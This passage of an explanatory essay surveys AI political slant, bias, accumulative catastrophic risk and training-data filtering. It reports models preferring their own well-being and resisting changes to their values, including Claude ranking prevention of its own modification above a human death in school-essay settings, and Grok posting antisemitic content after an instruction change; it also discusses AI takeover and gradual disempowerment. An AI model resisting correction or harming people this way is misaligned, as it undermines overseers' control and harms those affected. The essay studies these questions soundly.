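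*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) reports another independent test, which used 3,000 requests for political opinions. GPT-4o presented several reasonable viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers. Llama 3.3 took a side without acknowledging it in 8.1% of cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in about 21%. However, GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement with its labels.

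These results could all be right, because they concern different things. A chatbot might decline to give opinions, write equally good essays for both parties, and still habitually describe a disputed policy in the words that one party prefers. It would do well on a questionnaire and on paired prompts, but users who support the other party would think it was biased against them.

Newer work suggests that a model's answers also depend heavily on what it is doing when the question arises. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of countries on six traits, including which had "better vibes" and which was more democratic. They asked each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between two settings. On the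 most context-sensitive open model, rewording the question changed the choices significantly only 10% of the time. Asking the question on its own, which earlier researchers had treated as the neutral case, produced rankings unusually favourable to the rich countries of the Global North. Country rankings aren't party politics, but a test of party politics that uses only standalone questions could easily have the same problem.

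### Two corrections that went wrong

Whether slant is an alignment failure depends on whose intentions count, as it did for the landlord who wanted his software to discriminate. OpenAI writes in its post that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", so any slant in ChatGPT is a failure by the company's own standard. If a political party built a chatbot to campaign for it, the slant would be what the party intended. Google and xAI are clearer cases of failure, because each tried to correct one kind of slant and produced another that it disowned.

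Image generators trained on pictures from the internet tend to draw doctors and executives as white men. Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people instead. In February 2024 users discovered that it also did this for German soldiers of the Second World War and America's founding fathers, and that it refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post that the tuning had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended, so that it treated harmless requests as sensitive.

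This looks like another proxy failure. Showing a varied set of faces is a sensible proxy for fair representation when someone asks for "a doctor", but a terrible one when they ask for historical people whose appearance is known. Google wanted both fairness and accuracy, but tuned for something that delivered fairness at the expense of accuracy.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X. In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was parroting the established media and promised to fix it. On 8 July Grok's account posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised a few days later. It blamed an update to the code that feeds instructions to the bot, which had been active for 16 hours and was separate from the underlying language model. Among the instructions was one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending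 the politically correct, and another telling it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these led the bot to echo users' extremist posts for the sake of an engaging reply.

By that account, the outburst was an accident caused by outdated code, not a result of Musk's promised fix. But someone had written the instruction about political correctness to counter a perceived slant, and xAI listed that instruction among the causes. The behaviour resembled emergent misalignment, but it came from instructions given to an already trained model and stopped when xAI removed them.

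Grok 4, which xAI released the day after the incident, scored 96% on Anthropic's test that November. The score may well be accurate, but Anthropic sent each model one short request at a time, which wouldn't reveal what a bot does in the middle of an extremist conversation after someone has changed its instructions. A model can do well on average and still fail very badly in rare cases, as with the scoring errors that only an intensive search would find.

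### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) connects the two kinds of harm more directly. The study comes from the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement. The researchers asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in world poverty, or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because some models tend to answer "A" whichever option comes first. A "preference" here means only that the model picks one outcome more often than the other.

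They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce the choices. The method assumes that each outcome's utility varies a little from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the two averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If they differ by exactly the value of the square root, it picks the better one about 84% of the time. A model that chose at random, or went round in circles by picking *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, would fit such numbers poorly. Larger models fitted them better, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a circle.

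To find out how a model trades lives, the team included different numbers of people from different countries among the outcomes. They fitted a curve for each country,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives, and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o the answer was roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It ranked Chinese lives between American and Pakistani ones, with Pakistani lives the highest of the three, and it exchanged about ten Christians for one atheist. Mazeika and his colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference if someone asks it outright.

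By any ordinary standard, valuing people's lives differently according to nationality or religion is bias. The same procedure also produced results that worry safety researchers. In its choices, GPT-4o placed its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less favourable to outcomes in which their own values later changed, which could matter if developers need to correct them. More reassuringly, larger models generally ranked outcomes lower when an AI gained power through physical force. The models also clustered together politically, in line with earlier reports of a left-leaning slant. If the method works, slant, bias and a tendency to resist correction are features of one set of utilities, and a developer might fix them together.

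The team tried such a repair. They drew profiles of American citizens from census data, made half of them Democrats and half Republicans on average, and had a language model play six citizens for each question. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the votes. Its agreement with the majority of this simulated assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions outside the training set, and its political slant visibly shrank. This shows that the numbers can be changed, but it is harder to tell whether the new ones are better, because a language model played the citizens and they might have inherited its slant. It is also odd to have an assembly of Americans, even real ones, decide how much a Pakistani life is worth.

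Critics doubt that there are any utilities to repair. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced the model to favour one country's people over another's, it produced a hierarchy much as before. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time.

A defender of *Utility Engineering* could reply that an indifferent model would pick each country equally often once the order of the options was balanced, so a consistent hierarchy must come from something. That's right, but the cause may be trivial. A teacher who considers two essays equally good might always give the prize to the one with neater handwriting, but that wouldn't mean she thinks neat handwriting is worth ten times as much. Khan and colleagues didn't calculate exchange rates, so their experiment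 doesn't directly refute the ten-to-one figure. It does make it hard to take the figure as showing what GPT-4o would do if it were free to treat people equally.

The exchange rates are also delicate because they depend exponentially on the gap between utilities, so a modest change in that gap makes a large difference to the number of lives in a headline. Suppose that *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then matches *N* American lives when ln *N* = 2.3, so *N* is about 10. If the gap were 1.6, *N* would be about 5.

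Mazeika and his colleagues had found that the utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels or buried the questions in software logs. Trhlik and colleagues changed the task instead, testing five models, none of them GPT-4o, on 50 outcomes. The overall rankings hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the rankings of human lives were among the least stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another.

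(That figure can't be used to correct the ten-to-one result, because a ratio of utilities is not a ratio of lives. The more extreme ratios in the study, some above 100, may also mean little. A ratio explodes whenever the utility on the bottom is close to zero.)

One of their results would worry both camps. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, for six of seven world regions its choices ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death in that region. This happened for two regions in a video script and for none in the other three settings. A safety test that used only bare questions would have missed it. But it's not obvious that a line in an imaginary school essay shows anything about what Claude would do if someone were about to modify it.

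*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested that link between choosing and acting by offering models outcomes they had ranked highly, to see whether their work would improve. It didn't, although urging them to make an effort did improve it, so they had room to do better. The study concludes that misaligned-looking preferences of this kind are not necessarily a safety concern. *Utility Engineering* contains some evidence the other way. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Both findings may hold, because naming a favourite painting is a lot like answering another survey question, whereas working harder for a reward is closer to what people mean by wanting something.

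*Utility Engineering* shows that researchers can use one method to look for both problems, which is useful. There is much weaker evidence that the method has found a single, stable system of values that an AI would act on.

### Musk's argument about truth

Musk has made the boldest connection between slant and catastrophe. "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly," he wrote on Twitter in December 2022. In interviews since then, he has argued that developers train models to repeat politically approved falsehoods. He says a model trained this way puts ideology above truth and, once it is powerful enough, will impose that ideology regardless of the harm. His favourite example is Gemini, which in 2024 told users that one shouldn't misgender a celebrity even to prevent a nuclear war. Musk suggests that a powerful AI with that priority might conclude that the surest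 way to prevent misgendering is to get rid of people. In April 2023 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that the remedy is an AI that seeks the truth above all, which would spare humanity because we are an interesting part of the universe.

The argument is right that Gemini's pictures of the founding fathers were false because of how Google had tuned the model. But most of what the tests measure as slant isn't lying. There is no fact about the right rate of income tax for a model to misstate, and an answer can be one-sided while every sentence in it is true. An answer can also be slanted without anyone planning it, because the training text or the people rating answers lean one way.

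It's less clear that a model trained to lie about politics would become dangerous in other ways. Emergent misalignment makes this somewhat more plausible than it seemed in 2022, but the effect depended on training examples in which the assistant seemed to deceive its user. Answers that are overly delicate about gender may or may not resemble deception closely enough to have the same effect. Someone could find out by training a model on slanted but sincere-sounding political answers and testing it for deceit.

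The weakest part of the argument is the step from an absurd answer to mass killing. Gemini's answer about nuclear war was a reply to an absurd question, not a plan. When Trhlik and his co-authors made models rank outcomes, the rankings of world events were the most stable, anchored by disasters such as nuclear war. And if a system did pursue one aim without limit, the political content of that aim would hardly matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender pursued revenue and engagement, which aren't political aims, and still destroyed what its designers had left out of its objective.

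This also undermines the remedy, because if almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, truth is no safer than other goals. A system that cared only about understanding the universe might want the Earth's resources for its instruments. It might find people interesting and still harm them, as entomologists kill beetles to study them. Knowing the truth makes a system more capable, but it doesn't ensure that the system treats people well.

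A better argument concerns honesty instead of ideology. People who supervise a powerful AI will often have to rely on what it reports about its own work, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. If developers reward a model for statements they know to be false, whether to please progressives, conservatives or shareholders, they give it practice in telling its supervisors what they want to hear. A safety researcher with no interest in politics would therefore have a reason to care about some kinds of political slant.

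### No agreed neutral point

Almost everybody opposes human extinction, so people of every party could agree that something had gone wrong if an AI system threatened to cause it. There is no such agreement about political slant, which may be the most serious obstacle to treating the two problems alike.

Fisher and colleagues argue that a neutral point doesn't exist. The position halfway between left and right is moderate, and moderates have political opponents too. Saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality depends on the view that tolerance and civility are good, which not everybody accepts. Neutrality also faces technical obstacles, since people choose the training data and rate the answers, and a model that was neutral on average could still be slanted in any one conversation.

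They conclude that developers should settle for approximations, and describe eight. When asked a question, a model can refuse to answer, avoid the question, present all reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and label the answer as slanted. Across many conversations, a system can treat all users alike, mirror each user's politics, or come with a description of its slant, perhaps like a nutrition label. A country can also have many chatbots with different slants, as it has many newspapers.

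All of these approximations have drawbacks. Refusing to answer avoids controversy but might leave members of a minority ignorant of their legal rights. Presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and can make a crank's view look like one side of a serious debate. Some of the approximations also contradict each other. A chatbot can't both give everyone the same answer and reflect each user's politics, so two developers equally sincere about neutrality could build opposite products.

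Political slant is largely a matter of balance, so errors in one direction can partly make up for errors in the other, and a mixture of left-wing and right-wing chatbots may be healthy. Catastrophic risk depends on the worst case. A terrorist needs only one chatbot that helps people make biological weapons, and other chatbots' refusals don't make up for it.

The American government has tried to require neutrality without defining it. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful about facts, admit uncertainty, and be nonpartisan tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. The order cites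 the historical pictures and the answer about misgendering and nuclear war as examples of what it is meant to prevent.

In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. Agencies were also to obtain from suppliers a way for users to report bad answers, and documents such as acceptable use policies and summaries of how a model works. The guidance did not set a minimum score for models. In practice this is close to what Fisher and her co-authors call system transparency, in which the supplier discloses the slant and the buyer judges it.

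That is probably as much as a government can sensibly ask for, but the order also shows the difficulty, because it labels one side's doctrine a dogma and none of the other side's. Supporters can reply that it named the slant that existed, and the Stanford finding that even Democrats perceived a leftward lean gives them some support. Opponents can object that a company dependent on federal contracts will now lean whichever way the president likes. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its even-handedness just as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Nothing in Anthropic's figures suggests that it rigged them, but a company in that position has a reason to choose a definition of neutrality that the government will accept.

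### Aligned to whom?

People who see one problem here can fairly reply that the agreement about extinction, though real, is shallow, because it covers only what a powerful AI must not do. Safety researchers also want such a system to follow somebody's intentions, and the political disagreement returns as soon as they say whose. A system that reliably obeyed the Chinese government, the American president or the board of a company might never threaten human survival, but billions of people would still consider it badly aligned. *Utility Engineering* began from a concern about AI risk but ends up asking whose values developers should encode, and it turns to a political institution, a citizens' assembly, for an answer.

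On this view, arguments over Gemini and Grok are early and fairly harmless versions of an argument about who controls powerful machines. The stakes rise as the systems take on more important work. Within a week of Grok's praise for Hitler, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI and three of its competitors. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's politics can still switch to another. But if a few systems with similar values did most of the work of governments and armies, people might have no alternative, and one group's values could become permanently entrenched.

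The reply shows that alignment can't be a purely technical matter, but slant and loss of control are still different failures. Engineers could learn to build a system that accepts being switched off without settling any dispute about taxes or gender, and they could also build one that every party considered fair but nobody could switch off. The question "Aligned to whom?" has an answer only if the people it is meant to identify can make the system do what they want. Even developers can't always do that yet, as Google and xAI found.

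## Can present-day harms add up to a catastrophe?

Someone who doubts that an unfair loan system and a runaway AI agent have the same fault might still believe that enough unfairness, fake content and unemployment could bring down a society.

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present-day harms could add up to a catastrophe. She had signed both of the rival statements of 2023, and she thinks social and existential risks should not be treated as wholly separate. Her paper introduced the distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. The standard example of a decisive catastrophe is a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips, which kills everyone so that nobody can switch it off and because human bodies contain useful material. She compares the accumulative kind to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the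 total may do irreversible damage.

The damage spreads differently in the two cases. A superintelligence could reach every part of the economy, and nothing would naturally limit its growth. In the accumulative case, many less powerful AI systems each disturb one area, such as news or finance, and the disturbances later interact and grow.

### A blackout in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story about 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

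In her 2040, AI assistants and internet-connected household devices are everywhere. Propagandists tailor fake evidence to each person's prejudices, making rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack fridges and mirrors, first to steal identities and later to combine the devices into networks that can attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs. Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens so closely that people stop saying what they think. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. AI systems also profile some people in discriminatory ways, which deepens existing inequalities.

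Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already destabilised by AI, crash, and people riot. Years of disinformation have divided them so deeply that nobody can restore order. The turmoil magnifies AI errors that had seemed minor, and hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Every government is too busy with its own emergency to help the others. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

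The attack does the first damage, and the society then collapses because it cannot respond. A society with savings, trusted officials and friendly neighbours might have managed without power for a few weeks while engineers repaired the grid.

The story is a poor test of the hypothesis in one respect. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a sufficiently weakened society, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. This makes it hard to tell how much of the ruin comes from the accumulated harms and how much from the attack. A regional power cut of the kind that engineers now fix within days would have been a better trigger.

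### AI as a risk factor

AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without directly causing it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, point out that the world already faces threats from nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. They borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential *risk factor*, which may not threaten humanity by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might leave most people alive but could push the countries involved towards using nuclear weapons or developing something worse.

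They argue that existing AI can be a risk factor too, mainly through its effects on power and on the security of information. The mere belief among American and Chinese leaders that they are in a race for AI could discourage cooperation and tempt both sides to neglect safety. AI companies have also become hard for governments to control. When Australia proposed in February 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. The government and the companies eventually reached an agreement, but governments may have similar trouble making such companies take precautions.

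To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the world has a 10% chance of a severe crisis in the coming decade, and institutions fail to contain such a crisis 10% of the time. The chance of an uncontained crisis is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If distrust doubles the failure rate, that chance rises to 2%, even though a crisis is no more likely. Another harm, such as easier cyberattacks, might double the chance of a crisis instead.

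| Illustration (invented numbers) | Severe crisis | Institutions fail to contain it | Uncontained crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither harm | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Distrust only | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Easier cyberattacks only | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Both harms | 20% | 20% | 4% |

Each harm alone adds one percentage point, but together they add three. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) centers on this kind of interaction. A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that make each other worse. Bales breaks the idea into three claims: that AI will cause several distinct harms, that their interaction will make the total much worse than the sum of the parts, and that the total could be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He assumes that power is at first divided among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds anything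 like the paperclip machine.

His main addition is to explain why harms as different as unemployment and cyberattacks should interact. Many of them weaken a society's general ability to deal with problems. Inequality can breed unrest and coup attempts. Constant emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people who have private doctors and live in gated communities may not notice what is going wrong, and have less reason to fix it. If disinformation spreads, people may not agree on what the problem is.

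Bales also argues that accumulative harms could make a decisive takeover easier. An AI would need to be extraordinarily capable to seize power from a well-run society, but a much less capable one could succeed if people had already handed most important decisions to machines and were too divided to organise resistance. So even someone who worries only about a sudden AI takeover has a reason to care about slow damage to institutions.

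### Losing influence while the economy grows

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires no blackout or machine rebellion. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy but also, less obviously, because these systems have always needed people to run them. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies sell coffee to ordinary people because ordinary people have money, and they have money mainly because employers need their work. Similarly, a government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to educate and listen to them.

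If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, this dependence ends. Companies that keep their human staff lose out to those that don't, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. People might seek new laws to protect their position, but the firms that profit from automation can use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but no longer decide much. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete them for land and energy, and they can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from lost jobs to unmet basic needs, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in that path, by making sure people's needs are met.

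As Kulveit and colleagues stress, this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its designers intended.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, had already allowed for such cases. They sort large-scale harms from AI by accountability, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they did it deliberately. One category covers harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible. For example, in the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted so badly that the American stock market lost over a trillion dollars in value within minutes. People later stepped in and reversed the damage.

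Critch and Russell imagine a slower version that nobody reverses. Companies automate their management one after another, because those that refuse can't compete. Products become cheaper and the average quality of life improves. But automated firms in construction, transport and manufacturing increasingly trade with each other, until they can keep going with no human workers or customers. By the time people are sure these firms are working against them, they depend on the firms too heavily to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out.

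### Which links have evidence?

The evidence is strongest for the beginning of the chain, where deployed AI systems plainly cause several kinds of harm. Some of that evidence has become stronger since these accounts appeared. In a paper he finished in February 2025, Bales called language models' hacking abilities rudimentary, but seventeen months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

It is less clear that these harms are already weakening societies' ability to cope. Disinformation is important to both the 2040 scenario and the polycrisis, yet Bales grants that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. He links inequality to unrest using arguments by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson about how unequal societies become unstable. If they are right, inequality is dangerous, but it is unclear how much of it AI will cause.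 Bales notes that AI might increase the demand for human work by raising productivity or creating new tasks.

There is no direct evidence for the step from a weakened society to an irreversible collapse, and there could hardly be any before a collapse happened. Bales calls his arguments about this step speculative, and Kasirzadeh wants researchers to test hers with computer simulations.

Bales reasonably replies that when NASA plans a space mission, its engineers study failures that are plausible enough to matter, without first proving that they will happen. He deliberately concentrates on how things could go badly and leaves out benefits such as better defences against hackers. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it produces a list of things to check rather than a forecast.

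### Do societies recover between shocks?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include only feedback that makes matters worse. Their scenarios show little resistance, though people do notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the weavers were. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

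This isn't entirely fair to Kasirzadeh. In her diagram, the line for accumulative risk zigzags upwards, with dips for local recoveries, and she argues that accumulated damage reduces a society's capacity to correct itself. But she doesn't show that damage would build up faster than people repaired it, which her hypothesis requires.

The earlier illustration shows how much restoring trust matters. If the risk of an uncontained crisis is 1% in every decade, the risk over a century is about 9.6%. If distrust keeps the risk at 2% in every decade, the total is about 18.3%. If distrust lasts for one decade and trust then returns, the total is about 10.5%, only about one percentage point higher than if there had been no distrust.

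The best reply comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that people recovered from earlier upheavals while economies and armies still needed them. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, so workers who are no longer needed can't threaten much by stopping work. Likewise, soldiers can't protect a crowd by refusing to fire on it if machines have replaced them. If this is right, past recoveries are a poor guide to a world in which AI does most of the work. The argument supports the 2040 scenario less, because people in that scenario still do plenty of work that they could withhold.

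Jedlička concedes part of this. He warns against *survivorship bias*, the mistake of judging the odds only from the cases that turned out well, and sees no guarantee that humanity would be as lucky with machines smarter than people. Resistance may also do damage. He imagines a violent conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could start such a conflict before that AI exists.

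### Is "existential" the right word?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than theirs was. Her example is Covid-19, which quickly grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. Covid is good evidence that damage can spread fast, but not that it would be permanent, since the same connections also carried vaccines.

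An uncontained crisis is therefore not yet an existential catastrophe, so the illustration needs a third number, the chance that the survivors could never rebuild. If that chance is one in a hundred, distrust raises the existential risk from 0.01% to 0.02%. Preventing even a tiny chance of losing everything from doubling may be worth a great effort, but calling the risk "existential" depends on this third number, which is the least certain part of the argument.

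Kulveit and colleagues can more easily explain why the loss would be permanent, because people without influence couldn't win it back. Their milder outcome is harder to call existential, since everyone might be richer than today. It qualifies only as a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and anyone who takes "existential" to mean extinction will misunderstand it. They do argue that extinction could follow, because keeping people alive takes resources that AI systems might put to other uses.

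Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker version of her thesis, about accumulative *catastrophic* risk. This version is much easier to defend, because a collapse that killed millions and took fifty years to repair would still be a catastrophe.

### What part does bias play?

Bias plays a small part in these arguments. Bales doesn't list it among the harms. Kulveit and colleagues say they aren't arguing about whether present institutions are just. They do claim that where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively. A company that profits from discrimination would be an example. In the 2040 scenario, discriminatory profiling falls under the R in MISTER, but the story would be almost the same without it, because the power would still go out and the markets would still crash.

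Critch and Russell give bias a larger role. They name racism among the things that can weaken a civilisation's ability to function and survive, and tell a story about it. Employers start using a free algorithm to predict whether a job applicant will be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past convicts struggle to find work, and more of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm, which directs them towards the unemployed, and each arrest raises the person's predicted risk of another.

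They then ask how all of humanity could become disempowered in a similar way, and answer with their story about automated firms. Both stories involve a harmful loop that nobody is in charge of, but nothing in the first leads to the second. The firms could take over in the same way in a country where hiring was perfectly fair.

The most likely path from present-day harms to catastrophe is a loss of trust, because people whom the state has wronged may stop believing it, even in an emergency. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over false fraud accusations against thousands of families. This shows that injustice can shake a state, but the country held its elections two months later, which looks more like recovery than decay. Some unjust societies are also stable. The southern American states enforced racial segregation by law for well over half a century without the country's institutions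 collapsing.

Political slant may lead to catastrophe more directly than bias does. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI tools already influence how people phrase their thoughts and what they create. If most people came to rely on a few chatbots with the same political lean, those who disagreed with it might give up on shared sources of information. This would add to the distrust that the other accounts describe, but nobody has measured how large the effect would be.

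Looking for such paths also raises a moral objection. If bias mattered only because it could contribute to a collapse, the bias that mattered most would be the kind most likely to cause riots. Discrimination against a small, poor and scattered group would hardly count compared with discrimination against a large, well-organised one, although the small group's members are the least able to protect themselves. The Black patients whom the hospital software underrated needed care whether or not their exclusion threatened anyone else.

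Someone who believes in accumulative risk can accept this. A harm can be wrong in itself and also dangerous to others, and the danger is another reason to prevent it. Kasirzadeh says in a footnote that not all social or ethical risks have existential implications, and her argument doesn't require anyone to neglect those that don't.

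## Would cleaning the training data reduce both kinds of harm?

Many people who want a single framing blame the text that models learn from. The internet contains racist jokes, partisan commentary, technical papers that could help someone make a weapon, and stories about murderous computers. If prejudice, political slant and dangerous abilities all enter a model through this text, removing the harmful parts before training should reduce all three. People who hold this view often call the data poisoned and argue that it gives a model a distorted picture of the world. In their view, this distortion makes the model unfair to some groups now and will make it dangerous to everyone once hospitals, governments and armies rely on it.

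Removing text early also has a practical advantage over correcting a model later, because nobody can restore what the model never learned. Post-training usually suppresses what a model has learned without erasing it, and a little further training can bring it back.

The idea can't explain every case of bias. The hospital software that underestimated how sick Black patients were learned from accurate spending records, which contained no hateful passages to delete. Several teams have run a fairer test by training language models from scratch on cleaned and uncleaned text.

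### Bias in harmless sentences

Philip Resnik, a computational linguist, argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) that no amount of cleaning would be enough. His argument starts from pretraining, which rewards a model for matching the probabilities of human writing. The model therefore learns whatever shapes that writing, including grammar, facts about the world and people's prejudices.

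His main example is the word "nurse". Nurses work in health care, often wear blue at work, and are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Working in health care is part of what "nurse" means. The other two are only facts about nurses today, and the dress is likely because most nurses are women. Nobody minds if a visitor uses blue clothing to find a nurse on a ward. But a party guest who took a woman in a dress for a nurse more readily than a man in a suit would be behaving badly, even though the woman is statistically more likely to be one. All three facts help to predict the next word, and nothing in pretraining marks the third as off limits.

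Even if a developer deleted every sexist post from the training data, millions of sentences like "The nurse finished her shift" would remain, and a model could learn from them that nurses are women. A filter that checks sentences one at a time would not remove them, because none is harmful on its own. The developer could add sentences about male nurses until the pronouns balanced, but would then have to do the same for other jobs, nationalities and religions, and decide each time which patterns were objectionable.

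Resnik doubts that post-training can finish the job. When developers train a model on people's preferences, they typically maximise something like

average reward − β · (distance from the pretrained model),

where β sets how heavily the training penalises change. If β is too small, the model may drift into gibberish that happens to score well. If it is large, the model stays close to what it learned from human writing, prejudices included. Resnik cites an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans in flattering terms when asked directly, but still showed prejudice against people who wrote in African American dialect.

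Resnik's argument is convincing about where bias comes from but weaker on how much of it must remain. A model that predicts the writing of a sexist society will pick up some sexism, but later training might still reduce it to a level few people would notice. Resnik grants that there has been progress. He would prefer systems that represent a word's stable meaning separately from whatever tends to accompany it, though he offers this as a research direction, not a design.

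### How a filter works

To filter text, a developer must first define harm. The definition might cover insults aimed at a group but exclude news reports that quote them. People or a language model then label a sample of documents by that definition, and the developer trains a *classifier*, a smaller program that estimates the probability that a document is harmful. The developer then chooses a threshold and removes or rewrites every document that scores above it.

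Harmful documents are usually rare, so even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose 10,000 documents in a collection of a million are harmful. With a low threshold, the classifier catches 90% of them, or 9,000, and wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 harmless documents, or 49,500. About 85% of what it removes is harmless. With a higher threshold, it might catch only 70% of the harmful documents and wrongly flag 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would then remove 7,000 harmful and 4,950 harmless documents, but leave 3,000 harmful ones in the training data.

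Engineers call the harmful share of what a filter removes its *precision*, and the share of all harmful documents that it catches its *recall*. They often combine the two in an F1 score,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

The low threshold has an F1 score of 0.26 and the higher one 0.64. But as Resnik points out, using F1 means deciding that precision and recall matter equally. That may be reasonable for filtering out swearing, but someone worried about biological weapons might be willing to lose 49,500 harmless documents to catch another 2,000 dangerous ones.

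The average error rate can also hide an unfairly high rate for a minority that the filter is meant to protect. Suppose that 20,000 of the harmless documents are about such a minority, whose members jokingly use words that outsiders use as insults, and that the low threshold wrongly flags 30% of these documents. The filter then removes 6,000 harmless documents about the minority, and 43,500 of the other 970,000 harmless documents, or about 4.5%. The overall error rate is still 5%.

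### Who disappears from the data?

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, looked for this effect in real filters. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about filtering. They found no mention of a filter for harmful text in some reports, including those on DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral.

They then tried seven published filters on samples of web pages from August 2024. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people they could identify from a public database, which also gave each person's gender and origin. They use "post-colonial" to mean people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

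| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list that matched mostly sexual terms | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Word list of hate speech | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Classifier trained on toxic comments | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Classifier preferring pages like those popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

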